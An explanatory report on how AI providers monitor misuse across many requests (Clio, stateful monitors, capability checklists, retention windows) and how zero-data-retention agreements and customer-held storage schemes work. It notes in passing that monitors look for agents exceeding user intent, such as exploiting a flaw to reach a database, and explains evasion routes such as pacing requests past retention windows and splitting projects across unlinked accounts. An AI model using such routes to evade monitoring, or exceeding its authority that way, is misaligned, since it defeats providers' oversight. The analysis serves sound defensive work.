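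Clio uses a language model to write a short summary of each conversation, for example stating what the user asked for. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so similar summaries have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

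In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analyzing 10 million would cost about $4,900, which is unlikely to stop a large provider from using Clio.

Anthropic also uses Clio to study how people use Claude in general. To protect privacy in these studies, it tells the models to leave private details out of the summaries and descriptions, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any group whose description still reveals something private. Safety investigations skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check because their purpose is to find particular accounts. Their results can be traced to those accounts, and only a few authorised staff can see them. Organisations with zero data retention are left out.

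For example, Clio found a group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that simpler text-matching tools would have missed several of the operations Clio found.

Clio can also help find what other monitors miss. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with the share of conversations in it that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. Groups with high ratings but few flags pointed to content the classifiers were missing. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

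Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also puts some innocent users in suspicious groups, so Anthropic does not close a user's account just because the user is in one.

### Linking accounts and working in real time

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes connecting accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other details attached to requests, in addition to similar content. The company used these details to trace competitors who were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. One prompt it gives as typical tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

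A monitor can also mistakenly link requests or accounts that belong to different people. Colleagues in an office may share a network address and a company credit card, and one business account may carry requests from thousands of that business's customers. If the monitor treats them all as one person, the combined evidence doesn't accurately describe any of them.

Clio analyses conversations after they have happened. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that links requests quickly enough to refuse a request before it is answered. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then compares the request's embedding with the centre of each existing group, which is much faster than comparing it with every stored request. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts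 a new group if none is close enough.

The system keeps the most suspicious requests from each group, without duplicates. When the sum of the highest few scores passes a threshold, or the latest request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to allow the latest one. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated cyber attacks divided among several accounts. They compared it with a monitor that used the same language model but had no memory.

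| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have completed part of the work by then. Memory clearly helped, but a provider could hardly refuse 1.47% of harmless conversations. Attackers also presumably account for far fewer than 1 in 100 real conversations, and Brown and colleagues found that memory's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large. One likely reason is that more harmless requests then score high by chance. A group's score would be more useful for choosing cases to investigate than for refusing requests automatically.

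### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at 1 to 100,000, and that each request it sends is 1.5 times likelier to come from an attacker than from an ordinary user. Each request then multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after n requests

odds = 1.5ⁿ ÷ 100,000

One request raises the odds of misuse to only about 1 to 67,000, which is far too low to establish it. Twenty requests raise them to about 1 to 30, and 40 raise them to about 110 to 1, even though no request is more suspicious than the first.

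If the attacker spreads the 40 requests evenly over 60 days, a monitor with a 30-day retention window can examine only about 20 at a time. The odds that the account belongs to an attacker then reach only 1 to 30, so the monitor has to treat it as probably innocent. Those odds are still useful, because an investigator who examined 31 such accounts would expect to find one attacker, but they would not justify closing all 31.

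The multiplication assumes that requests are independent once we know whether the sender is an attacker or an ordinary user, so that one request does not make the next more or less likely. Real requests are rarely like this. A lecturer preparing a course on malware might send 40 suspicious requests for the same innocent reason, and after the first few, the rest add little evidence. If every four requests provide as much evidence as one, the 40 count as 10, and the odds are about 1 to 1,700 instead of 110 to 1. If all 40 are copies of the same request, they may count as only one.

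Correlating requests can also strengthen the evidence. Many web developers need a login page and many marketing departments need an e-mail template, but very few customers need a copy of another organisation's login page, code that stores the passwords people enter there, and an e-mail that directs people to it. A phisher needs all three, so the combination can be much stronger evidence than the separate scores suggest.

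A wrongly linked group violates the assumption in another way. If 40 employees each send one such request and the monitor treats them as one person, it calculates odds of 110 to 1 that this person is an attacker, even though none of the employees is.

### What the provider has to keep

Anthropic described 30-day retention as "essential" in a risk report quoted by Axios. However, the calculation above needs only a running total. A provider could update the odds after each request, store the new figure and delete the text. After 60 days, it would reach the same odds of 110 to 1.

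AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has described something similar for Bedrock, its service for using models from several companies. It says it uses classifier results to identify "recurring behavior" and does not store prompts or responses. The later wording in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows for storage or review in limited circumstances. AWS's example shows that a provider can operate this way, but neither version gives detection rates, so readers can't tell how much misuse it misses.

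A running total cannot distinguish 40 copies of one request from 40 parts of a project, even though the two should lead to very different conclusions. To correct for correlation between requests, the monitor needs some record of what each one contained.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a compromise between a single score and the full text. Their system keeps a checklist for each user of the capabilities that the model's answers have provided, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends e-mail. For each session, a language model reads the answers and marks the items they contain. The system then combines the sessions:

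user's checklist = session 1 OR session 2 OR … OR session n

Experts list items for each kind of attack, and the system marks an item as 1 for a user if any of the user's sessions provided it and 0 otherwise. Repeated requests and harmless conversation don't change this record. The system flags a user who has collected a set share of the items for a particular kind of attack. An investigator can then see which items the user has, which is more informative than a score.

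Isak and Dressman compared the checklist with two other methods on 336 test cases.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Keep the 20 most suspicious messages and judge them together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Keep a checklist of capabilities | 75.0% | about 95% |

They do not state the checklist's precision directly, but it follows from its recall and its F1 score of 84.0%.

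Memory of either kind made a large difference, but the choice between the two mattered little in this test. If half the cases were attacks, the checklist caught only five more than the 20 saved messages did. The checklist's advantage was clearer when the researchers filled a user's history with 25 copies of one session. The copies displaced other evidence from the saved messages, and that method's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while the checklist's fell from 73% to 66%. Isak and Dressman also argue that harmless conversation dilutes a compressed history, but all the methods held up fairly well when they added harmless sessions.

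These results do not show that a checklist is ready for use on live traffic. If half the cases were attacks, as assumed above, the checklist wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 harmless users. At that rate, if 1 user in 100,000 were an attacker, it would flag nearly 5,000 harmless users for every attacker it caught. The test covered only phishing and incendiary devices, and it assumed each attacker used a single account.

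Even so, the checklist weakens the argument for keeping full text, because a provider could in principle mark the items while processing a session and then delete the conversation. How much the provider would lose by deleting it depends on the pattern of misuse.

| Pattern | What counts and metadata can show | What scores or checklists can add | What the text can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | Sudden bursts of requests | A run of flags on one subject | Whether the requests are versions of one prompt |
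| Stolen credentials | New locations, hours or volumes | A change in the kinds of request | Whether the new work fits the owner's business |
| Coordinated accounts | Shared payment methods, addresses or timing | The same unusual mix of requests | Shared wording or prompt structure |
| A divided project | Very little | Which listed parts a user has | How unlisted parts fit together |

Metadata is most useful for detecting thieves and large networks of accounts, because both tend to disturb normal patterns of use. It is almost no help in detecting a single customer who patiently splits a harmful project into ordinary tasks.

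Keeping the text of conversations also matters because nobody can list every danger in advance. If experts add an item to the checklist in June, they cannot apply it to conversations the provider deleted in May. Anthropic's search for past incidents in its hacking tests depended on stored transcripts. An investigator who has only the checklist results cannot tell whether a "password form" was for a phishing site or the customer's own website.

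A provider that saves space by keeping only text that scores above some low threshold may delete the requests it needs, because the individual parts of a divided project look ordinary.

Storing scores, checklists and summaries also carries risks. A record that someone at a bank obtained a phishing template could embarrass the bank even if the template was for staff training. Summaries can also reveal more than their designers intend. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered private medical details from its summaries in up to 65% of invented cases.

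Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot that let outside researchers use it. Testers hired for an independent privacy audit could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they had studied. They attacked the version with privacy protections, some of which Anthropic deliberately removes for safety investigations.

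### How long to keep it

For the attacker who sends 40 requests over 60 days, the length of the window makes an enormous difference.

| Retention window | Requests visible together | Odds that the account is an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | about 5 | 1 to 13,000 |
| 30 days | 20 | 1 to 30 |
| 44 days | 29 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 60 days | 40 | 110 to 1 |

If traffic is steady, a 60-day window stores twice as much data as a 30-day window, so a thief who copied the store would get twice as much. In this example, the extra month seems well worth the risk. It would not help detect an attacker who finishes in a week, and if an attacker took 120 days, the 60-day window would again contain only 20 requests.

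A retention window therefore limits how fast an attacker can send requests without being detected. An attacker who wants to stay at 20 requests in any 30 days would need about 600 days to send 400. However, 20 accounts could send them in 30 days if the provider failed to link the accounts. A provider that is poor at linking accounts may gain more by getting better at it than by storing everyone's data for longer.

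A provider needs to know how long real misuse campaigns last to choose a sensible retention window. Anthropic says only that it must keep data for "a meaningful period of time". Its public explanations do not compare 30 days with 7 or 90, so customers cannot judge what the last week of storage adds.

They also have to consider who might get the data. Anthropic's safeguards mainly limit access by its own employees. Anthropic says that, by default, none of them can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. This should discourage a curious employee, but reviewers could still remember confidential information they read, such as the details of a merger.

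An intruder may copy the storage without using the reviewers' system. Encryption helps if the intruder does not also get the keys. A court can subpoena whatever the provider is able to produce, however few of its employees may read it. Deleting the data protects against all these risks, although an intruder inside the provider's systems could still read new requests as they arrived.

Anthropic may also keep content beyond the 30 days if its automated systems flag it or the law requires it. Because most flags can be false, much of the content kept longest may belong to innocent customers, who lose some privacy as well as time when they are wrongly flagged.

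OpenAI disputes that its staff need access to the content, but it does not claim that a monitor can work without the content. The system it previewed in August 2026 also compares stored conversations, which are kept in the customer's own storage or encrypted with the customer's keys.

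## Reading a zero-data-retention agreement

A company that does not want a provider to store its conversations for 30 days can ask for zero data retention. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all offer some form of this, but they differ in which services they cover and what data they still keep.

Providers also revise their terms. Between June and December 2026, Anthropic renamed its existing agreement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from a newer arrangement that uses the customer's own storage. The terms below are Anthropic's as of December 4, 2026, OpenAI's as of November 23, 2026, and Microsoft's as of May 2026. Google's are dated August 28, 2025, so a buyer may want to check for a later version.

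### Four promises that are easy to confuse

A provider may promise not to train on customer data, not to store it, not to let staff read it, or not to scan it. A customer can have one of these without the others.

A provider's promise not to train on customer data does not limit storage of that data. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but its default logs may hold the same data for up to 30 days.

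A promise not to store data still lets the provider's software check it during the request, and it is separate from a promise that staff will not read it. By default, Microsoft has an AI model review flagged conversations and does not store them for that purpose, but an employee may read them if the model's confidence is too low. A provider could also store everything and let no one read it, but a thief or a court could still obtain the stored data.

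None of the four exempts customers from scanning in its zero-retention terms. Some Microsoft customers can apply separately to turn off the content filters, but Microsoft may still run automated reviews for abuse.

### Which products and endpoints does it cover?

ZDR applies only to some of an API's endpoints, which are addresses for particular functions such as chatting or uploading a file. At OpenAI, chat and speech transcription are eligible. Uploaded files, saved conversations, fine-tuning and batch jobs (large sets of requests that the provider processes later) are not, because they have to store data to work. Anthropic excludes files and batches for the same reason. It also excludes its code execution tool, the agents it hosts, and most of its own apps, and it has special rules for its Mythos-class models.

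Customers can send requests outside the agreement by accident, because excluded features keep working. Anthropic tells ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block an excluded feature, and OpenAI's excluded endpoints may store data even with ZDR switched on. A programmer who moves an overnight job to the batch endpoint takes those requests out of the agreement, probably without noticing. A software update can have the same effect. Versions of Anthropic's web search tool from February 2026 onwards run code to filter the results, which makes them ineligible for ZDR unless the customer turns the filtering off.

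The buyer should also check which accounts have ZDR. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a new department with its own organisation starts without it. OpenAI lets customers choose a setting for each project, and one of the options is no protection.

The terms for the same model can also depend on who sells it. Amazon's terms apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic's apply to Claude Platform on AWS, which is also on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own systems and does not give OpenAI the prompts, so customers who use the models there need an agreement with Microsoft.

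Some Google customers may not need to ask the company to stop logging their prompts for abuse monitoring. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company logs prompts for this purpose only if the customer is on its standard cloud terms and does not pay by invoice.

### What does the provider still store, and for how long?

Providers store content for two main reasons. They keep abuse-monitoring logs to investigate misuse, and they keep data that a feature will need later, such as an uploaded file or an earlier conversation. OpenAI calls this second kind of data "application state".

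OpenAI offers a separate control, Modified Abuse Monitoring, for customers who object only to the logs. It removes their content from the logs but leaves the storage features available. ZDR also removes content from the logs, and it overrides any instruction to save a response.

Microsoft's nearest equivalent to ZDR is also called modified abuse monitoring. It ends storage and human review for abuse monitoring, but features such as saved threads still store content in the customer's Azure account until the customer deletes it. Customers can confirm that the change has taken effect by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". If the setting is missing, Microsoft is still storing data for abuse monitoring.

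Providers may also briefly store data from requests the agreement covers. OpenAI may keep encrypted results of its calculations on a long prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating them. If the customer asks for a response to be generated in the background, OpenAI stores it on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. Anthropic keeps the template for a structured answer for up to 24 hours after its last use. A template normally contains only field names such as "diagnosis", but a careless programmer could include a patient's details.

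Anthropic gives no time limit for the safety classifier results it keeps under ZDR. OpenAI's terms are less clear. They exclude customer content from the logs but do not expressly exclude classifier results, which they describe as metadata derived from that content. Customers should ask each company what its classifier results contain and when it deletes them.

The largest exception at Anthropic is flagged content, which the company may keep for up to two years. In June 2026, Anthropic described this as a way to combat policy violations and malicious use. Under the December wording, an automated flag is explicitly enough for the company to keep the content.

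The amounts could be substantial. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 requests a day and the classifiers flag 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's trial of its probe-and-classifier system. If Anthropic kept every flagged request for the full two years, it would eventually hold

100,000 × 0.0005 × 730 = 36,500 requests

Anthropic does not publish how much flagged content it actually keeps for ZDR customers.

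### Who can read it?

At Microsoft, reviewers can open a conversation only if the system has flagged it or connected it to a possible pattern of abuse. They look up individual requests from secure workstations, and a manager has to approve it each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. Google also lets authorised employees assess flagged prompts, but it doesn't store prompts from customers with an approved opt-out.

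Microsoft warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". Reviewers confirm or correct the software's decisions, so removing them could allow more misuse, more false accusations, or both. Microsoft does not publish figures for either.

A customer without human review may therefore have to defend itself against a mistaken flag. Microsoft normally e-mails customers when it concludes they have misused a model and gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. It can restrict or suspend an account, and may ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce that risk. Customers with modified abuse monitoring should know in advance who will answer such an e-mail, and they need their own logs to answer it well.

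OpenAI can withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. A company that has promised its own clients zero retention should ask how much notice it would get.

The exception for possible child sexual abuse material requires no notice. OpenAI runs a classifier on images and files when customers submit them. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even under ZDR, because US law requires providers to report apparent cases. Few customers would object, but a children's hospital should know that an OpenAI employee may examine a clinical photograph if the classifier flags it by mistake.

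The table summarises the terms for customers who have ZDR or its nearest equivalent, apart from the row on default retention.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default retention | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | 30 days under the "standard" setting | Up to 30 days, suspicious prompts only | Up to 30 days, according to an employee |
| Approval | Required, with extra conditions | Required, through the sales team | Required, by form | Required; open only to customers with an account team or in an eligible programme |
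| Real-time checks | Continue | Continue | Opt-out covers only logging | Continue |
| Classifier results | Not expressly excluded | Kept, with no stated limit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human review | Images flagged as possible child abuse | Not ruled out for flagged content | No stored prompts to review | None |
| Features outside the promise | Files, batches, fine-tuning, saved conversations | Files, batches, code execution, hosted agents, tool connector | None listed | Files, batches, fine-tuning, saved threads |

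Two of the default periods need confirmation in the contract. Microsoft's main documentation gives no number, and the 30-day figure comes from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), an employee's answer on the company's support forum. Anthropic's settings page calls 30 days "standard", but its developer documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, except with its most capable models, and refers customers to a separate policy.

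Unfinished products can have different terms. Microsoft, for example, may store what customers send to preview features, and its staff may review anything its automated systems flag.

### What law can override the promise?

All four providers have to obey courts, and this mattered a lot when The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted the company to save ChatGPT's output as possible evidence.

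In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not commit to saving them. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

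OpenAI asked her the next day to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people (OpenAI, 2025). She declined, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He found it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

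OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists who was affected.

| Customers | Did OpenAI have to save their data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI stored the conversations |
| API customers without ZDR | Yes | OpenAI kept logs for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | The court excluded it on May 27 |
| ChatGPT Edu | No | OpenAI lists it as unaffected |
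| API customers using ZDR endpoints | No | OpenAI had no stored content to save |

A promise to delete data after 30 days holds only if nobody orders otherwise in that time. Customers without ZDR had that promise, and the order suspended it. The court left Enterprise customers out of the order, but another court might not. ZDR customers did not need an exemption for their prompts and answers, because the order covered logs and OpenAI had none for them.

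This protection is limited because a court could perhaps order a provider to start recording, although this one did not. Court orders can also cover any file, batch job or flagged conversation that a provider stores for a ZDR customer.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended OpenAI's general duty to save new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving output from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

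OpenAI said the remaining data came from April to September 2025. April is before the order, presumably because the previous month's logs still existed when Wang issued it. A document in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a related case, required OpenAI to draw random samples from the saved conversations of US consumers, starting with those from April 14. Some of those users may have deleted their conversations weeks before Wang ordered OpenAI to keep them.

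In October 2025, OpenAI said it was not handing the saved data to anyone at that time. But courts can order a company to disclose data as well as store it. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang told OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing books and news articles.

### What do third parties keep?

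A ZDR agreement does not bind the companies that run outside tools. A model may reach these tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

The customer's software can also undo the benefit of ZDR. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, zero retention does not affect application logs, prompt traces, chat histories or search indexes that the customer creates. Programmers often turn on detailed logging to find a fault and forget to turn it off.

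Suppose a hospital has a Legacy ZDR agreement with Anthropic and wants a summary of a patient's records for the family doctor. Its software uploads the records as a PDF through Anthropic's Files API. The software then asks Claude to write the summary and to use Anthropic's MCP connector to check the patient's medicines against an outside company's database. Claude returns the summary a few seconds later.

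| What remains | Who has it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF | Anthropic | Until the hospital deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the hospital has set |
| Data that the connector handled | Anthropic | As long as its standard policy allows |
| The query about the medicines | The database company | As long as its own policy allows |
| Safety classifier results | Anthropic | No stated limit |
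| The prompt and the summary | Anthropic, only if flagged or if the law requires it | Up to two years if flagged |
| The records, the summary and any logs | The hospital | As long as its own rules require |

So the patient's full records may stay at Anthropic indefinitely, even though the hospital has a zero-retention agreement. The hospital should also ask whether the data "handled" by the connector includes the rest of the prompt, because the exclusion could be read broadly.

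Two changes would remove most of this. The hospital can put the PDF inside the request, which ZDR covers, instead of uploading it separately. It can also query the database from its own software. Claude would then return a request to check certain medicines, and the hospital's software would send only their names to the database company and pass the result back to Claude in the next call. The database company would learn that somebody takes those medicines, but not who. Anthropic would keep only the classifier results, unless it flagged the conversation or had a legal duty to keep it.

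The same workflow at OpenAI would also leave an uploaded file in storage until the hospital deleted it. However, OpenAI does not exclude the use of MCP servers from ZDR, and warns only that the outside service follows its own policy.

A US hospital may be better off with a different agreement, which Anthropic calls HIPAA readiness after the American health privacy law. Anthropic recommends it to organisations that handle patient data and tells them they do not also need ZDR. HIPAA readiness allows some storage, with encryption, access controls and a record of who has seen the data. The hospital's original design used the Files API and the MCP connector, which would have worked under ZDR but left data stored. HIPAA readiness blocks both features because they are not eligible, so the design would have produced an error message.

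ZDR does not replace the contract that HIPAA requires. For example, Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages is eligible for ZDR but not covered for patient data.

### Privacy and safety are separate claims

The privacy case for ZDR is strong, because nobody can steal or subpoena a conversation that does not exist. Suppose an intruder copies a provider's stored conversations and then watches new ones arrive for a day before the provider notices. The intruder gets about 31 days of conversations from a customer with 30-day retention and steady traffic, but only one day from a customer with ZDR, plus anything kept under an exception. The preservation order is a real example of ZDR customers keeping a protection that others lost.

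OpenAI also points to organisations that cannot accept any data storage. Without ZDR, a law firm in that position may have to run a weaker model on its own machines or use no model at all.

Customers usually have to trust that the provider is following the agreement. Microsoft's "ContentLogging" value shows how the company has configured an account, which can help catch an administrative mistake, but it does not prove what happens inside Microsoft's systems. An independent audit would be better evidence of compliance.

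The claim that ZDR makes AI systems safer, in the sense of preventing misuse or stopping agents that exceed their authority, has much less support. One argument for it is that stored prompts can themselves be dangerous. A security firm's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws, which someone who stole the conversations could exploit. Another is that OpenAI approves ZDR customers individually and makes them responsible for their own users' conduct, including any moderation or reporting that the law requires. This could lead to better supervision, since a hospital, for example, knows far more than OpenAI about what its staff should be doing. But OpenAI publishes no evidence that approved customers misuse its models less or monitor their users well.

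Judging by their terms, the providers seem to regard ZDR as a constraint on safety work. Microsoft expects detection to be worse without human review, and it applies stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring on some of its advanced models. OpenAI reserves the right to end ZDR for a customer when it is investigating a severe risk.

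## Monitoring across requests when the provider keeps no content

From June 2026, businesses had to give up zero data retention, at least in part, to use Anthropic's most capable models. By the end of November, Anthropic was testing an alternative in which the customer stores the conversations, and OpenAI had previewed a similar system. In both designs, software compares a customer's conversations over time, but the provider's staff do not read them.

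### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under the rule, Anthropic or the cloud company that sells the model stores every prompt and response for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule as of November, all from the Fable and Mythos families. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for businesses using other Claude models.

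A business with ZDR could turn on storage for only one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft's cloud, it needed a separate subscription to do this. On Amazon Bedrock, some teams turned on the equivalent setting for a whole account to use the models, and Anthropic withdrew both three days later. InfoQ (2026) advised those teams to restore zero retention, because the setting would otherwise stay on.

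Anthropic thought its business would be at greater risk if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, according to a company report that Metz quotes. Anthropic said that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion may be visible only across many requests, and that it wanted to be conservative with models this capable.

Customers mostly accepted that argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic says a company that adds another "trusted data vendor" has to notify its customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because of privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, a post on a personal website, claims that Microsoft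 told its employees the day after Fable 5's release not to use it for work, though this is weak evidence.

Many customers objected more to who reviewed their content than to the review itself. Rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price, and the customers' own staff already have the training and clearance to handle such material.

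On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering ZDR rather than follow Anthropic's example. It noted that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. Competition probably sped up this work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

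Anthropic still requires customers who use EFS with its most capable models to keep 30 days of conversations, contrary to the headline in CX Today. Customers can store these conversations in their own cloud accounts.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank uses Claude through Anthropic's API and turns on every part of EFS. The bank first sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Google, along with encryption keys, access rules and a log of every access. Anthropic has also announced support for Microsoft's storage, but the beta started without it.

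When an employee sends a request, the usual real-time checks run and Claude answers. Anthropic's systems then write an encrypted record of the exchange to the bank's storage and delete their temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that these records can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Anthropic calls them "Sealed Safety Data" in its documentation.

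Monitoring software later reads the records together. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software performs "occasional 15-minute scans". Metz's article does not give the interval between scans. The software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that go beyond what the user intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

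If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi lists the report's contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect it from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the system where its security team already receives alerts.

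The bank's staff review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, which receives its own alert and some metadata but cannot read the conversations. However, Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the sealed records directly either, so the bank would be wise to keep its own readable logs and to check before an emergency that it can match them to the identifiers in a Safety Case.

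If the records are sealed, an intruder who copied the bank's storage would get text that is hard to use, and an employee with access to the storage could not browse colleagues' conversations. Sealing may also protect Anthropic, since competitors could otherwise use the model's reasoning to train their own models. The bank's readable logs lack this protection, so the bank has to secure them separately.

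Which company runs the scan depends on where the bank buys Claude. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that on Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Some banks may prefer this because they already trust Amazon or Google with their records and would not have to trust Anthropic with them too.

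### Storage, keys and missing features

EFS offers three options that customers can choose separately: storage in the customer's account, encryption with the customer's key, and review by software alone. A bank whose supplier says it "uses EFS" should therefore ask which options the supplier has chosen, because the supplier's conversations may still be on Anthropic's servers.

A customer who manages the encryption key for data that Anthropic stores can cut off the company's access to that data. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the company loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour after the customer disables the key. If the customer deletes the key, nobody at Anthropic can recover the data. The key protects only data written after it takes effect, and the customer cannot remove or replace it once it is attached.

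If customers could switch off decryption and keep using the model, they could also switch off the monitoring. The provider can prevent this by refusing new requests whenever a scan fails. Assessors should test this safeguard by withdrawing the key, and by deleting the stored records, to see whether the model still answers.

The three options remove some features, though Anthropic says that none of them changes the model's behaviour, the price of the API or its usage limits. With a customer-managed key, the most capable models cannot use structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format, such as the fields of a database. Under EFS, the API also rejects new batch jobs, and Anthropic's agent-hosting service will not run. A customer can still run an agent from its own software, which sends each step to Claude as an ordinary request.

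Refusing these requests is safer than what Anthropic does with most other excluded features, such as file uploads, which still work but are not covered by EFS or by older ZDR agreements.

The contract should also specify what happens to flagged content. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage, but Anthropic's general terms do not exempt EFS from the two-year exception for flagged conversations. If that exception applies, Anthropic could keep the conversations the customer most wanted to keep private.

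Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer's cloud company charges for storage, for reading and writing data, and for moving it elsewhere. Turow expects the cost of storage to be "immaterial". A rough calculation supports him. If the bank sends 100,000 requests a day, each with 20,000 tokens of text at about four bytes per token, it stores

100,000 × 20,000 × 4 × 30 = 240 gigabytes

over 30 days. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $6 a month. Moving data can cost more. If a daily scan copied all 240 gigabytes out of the bank's cloud at 9 cents per gigabyte, the bill would be about $650 a month. That is still far less than the salary of one person to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer now has to staff that queue.

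### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's design also compares stored conversations automatically. In the version for ZDR customers, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was developing another version that stores the content on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

When the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can investigate with its own records and choose to send some of them to OpenAI in an appeal. The exception for possible child sexual abuse material still applies.

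OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The August preview leaves out many details that buyers would want from that paper, including where the scanning software runs, how long customers must keep their content and how the software identifies related interactions. Buyers should ask OpenAI for the paper and the current terms.

OpenAI says its staff cannot read customers' content in the preview because they have no copy of the customer's keys. But its software has to read the content to judge it, so the customer's key service must decrypt the data for that software, at least briefly. Whether staff can read the content therefore depends on whether an engineer could alter the software or copy its memory while it runs.

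### Confidential computing and remote attestation

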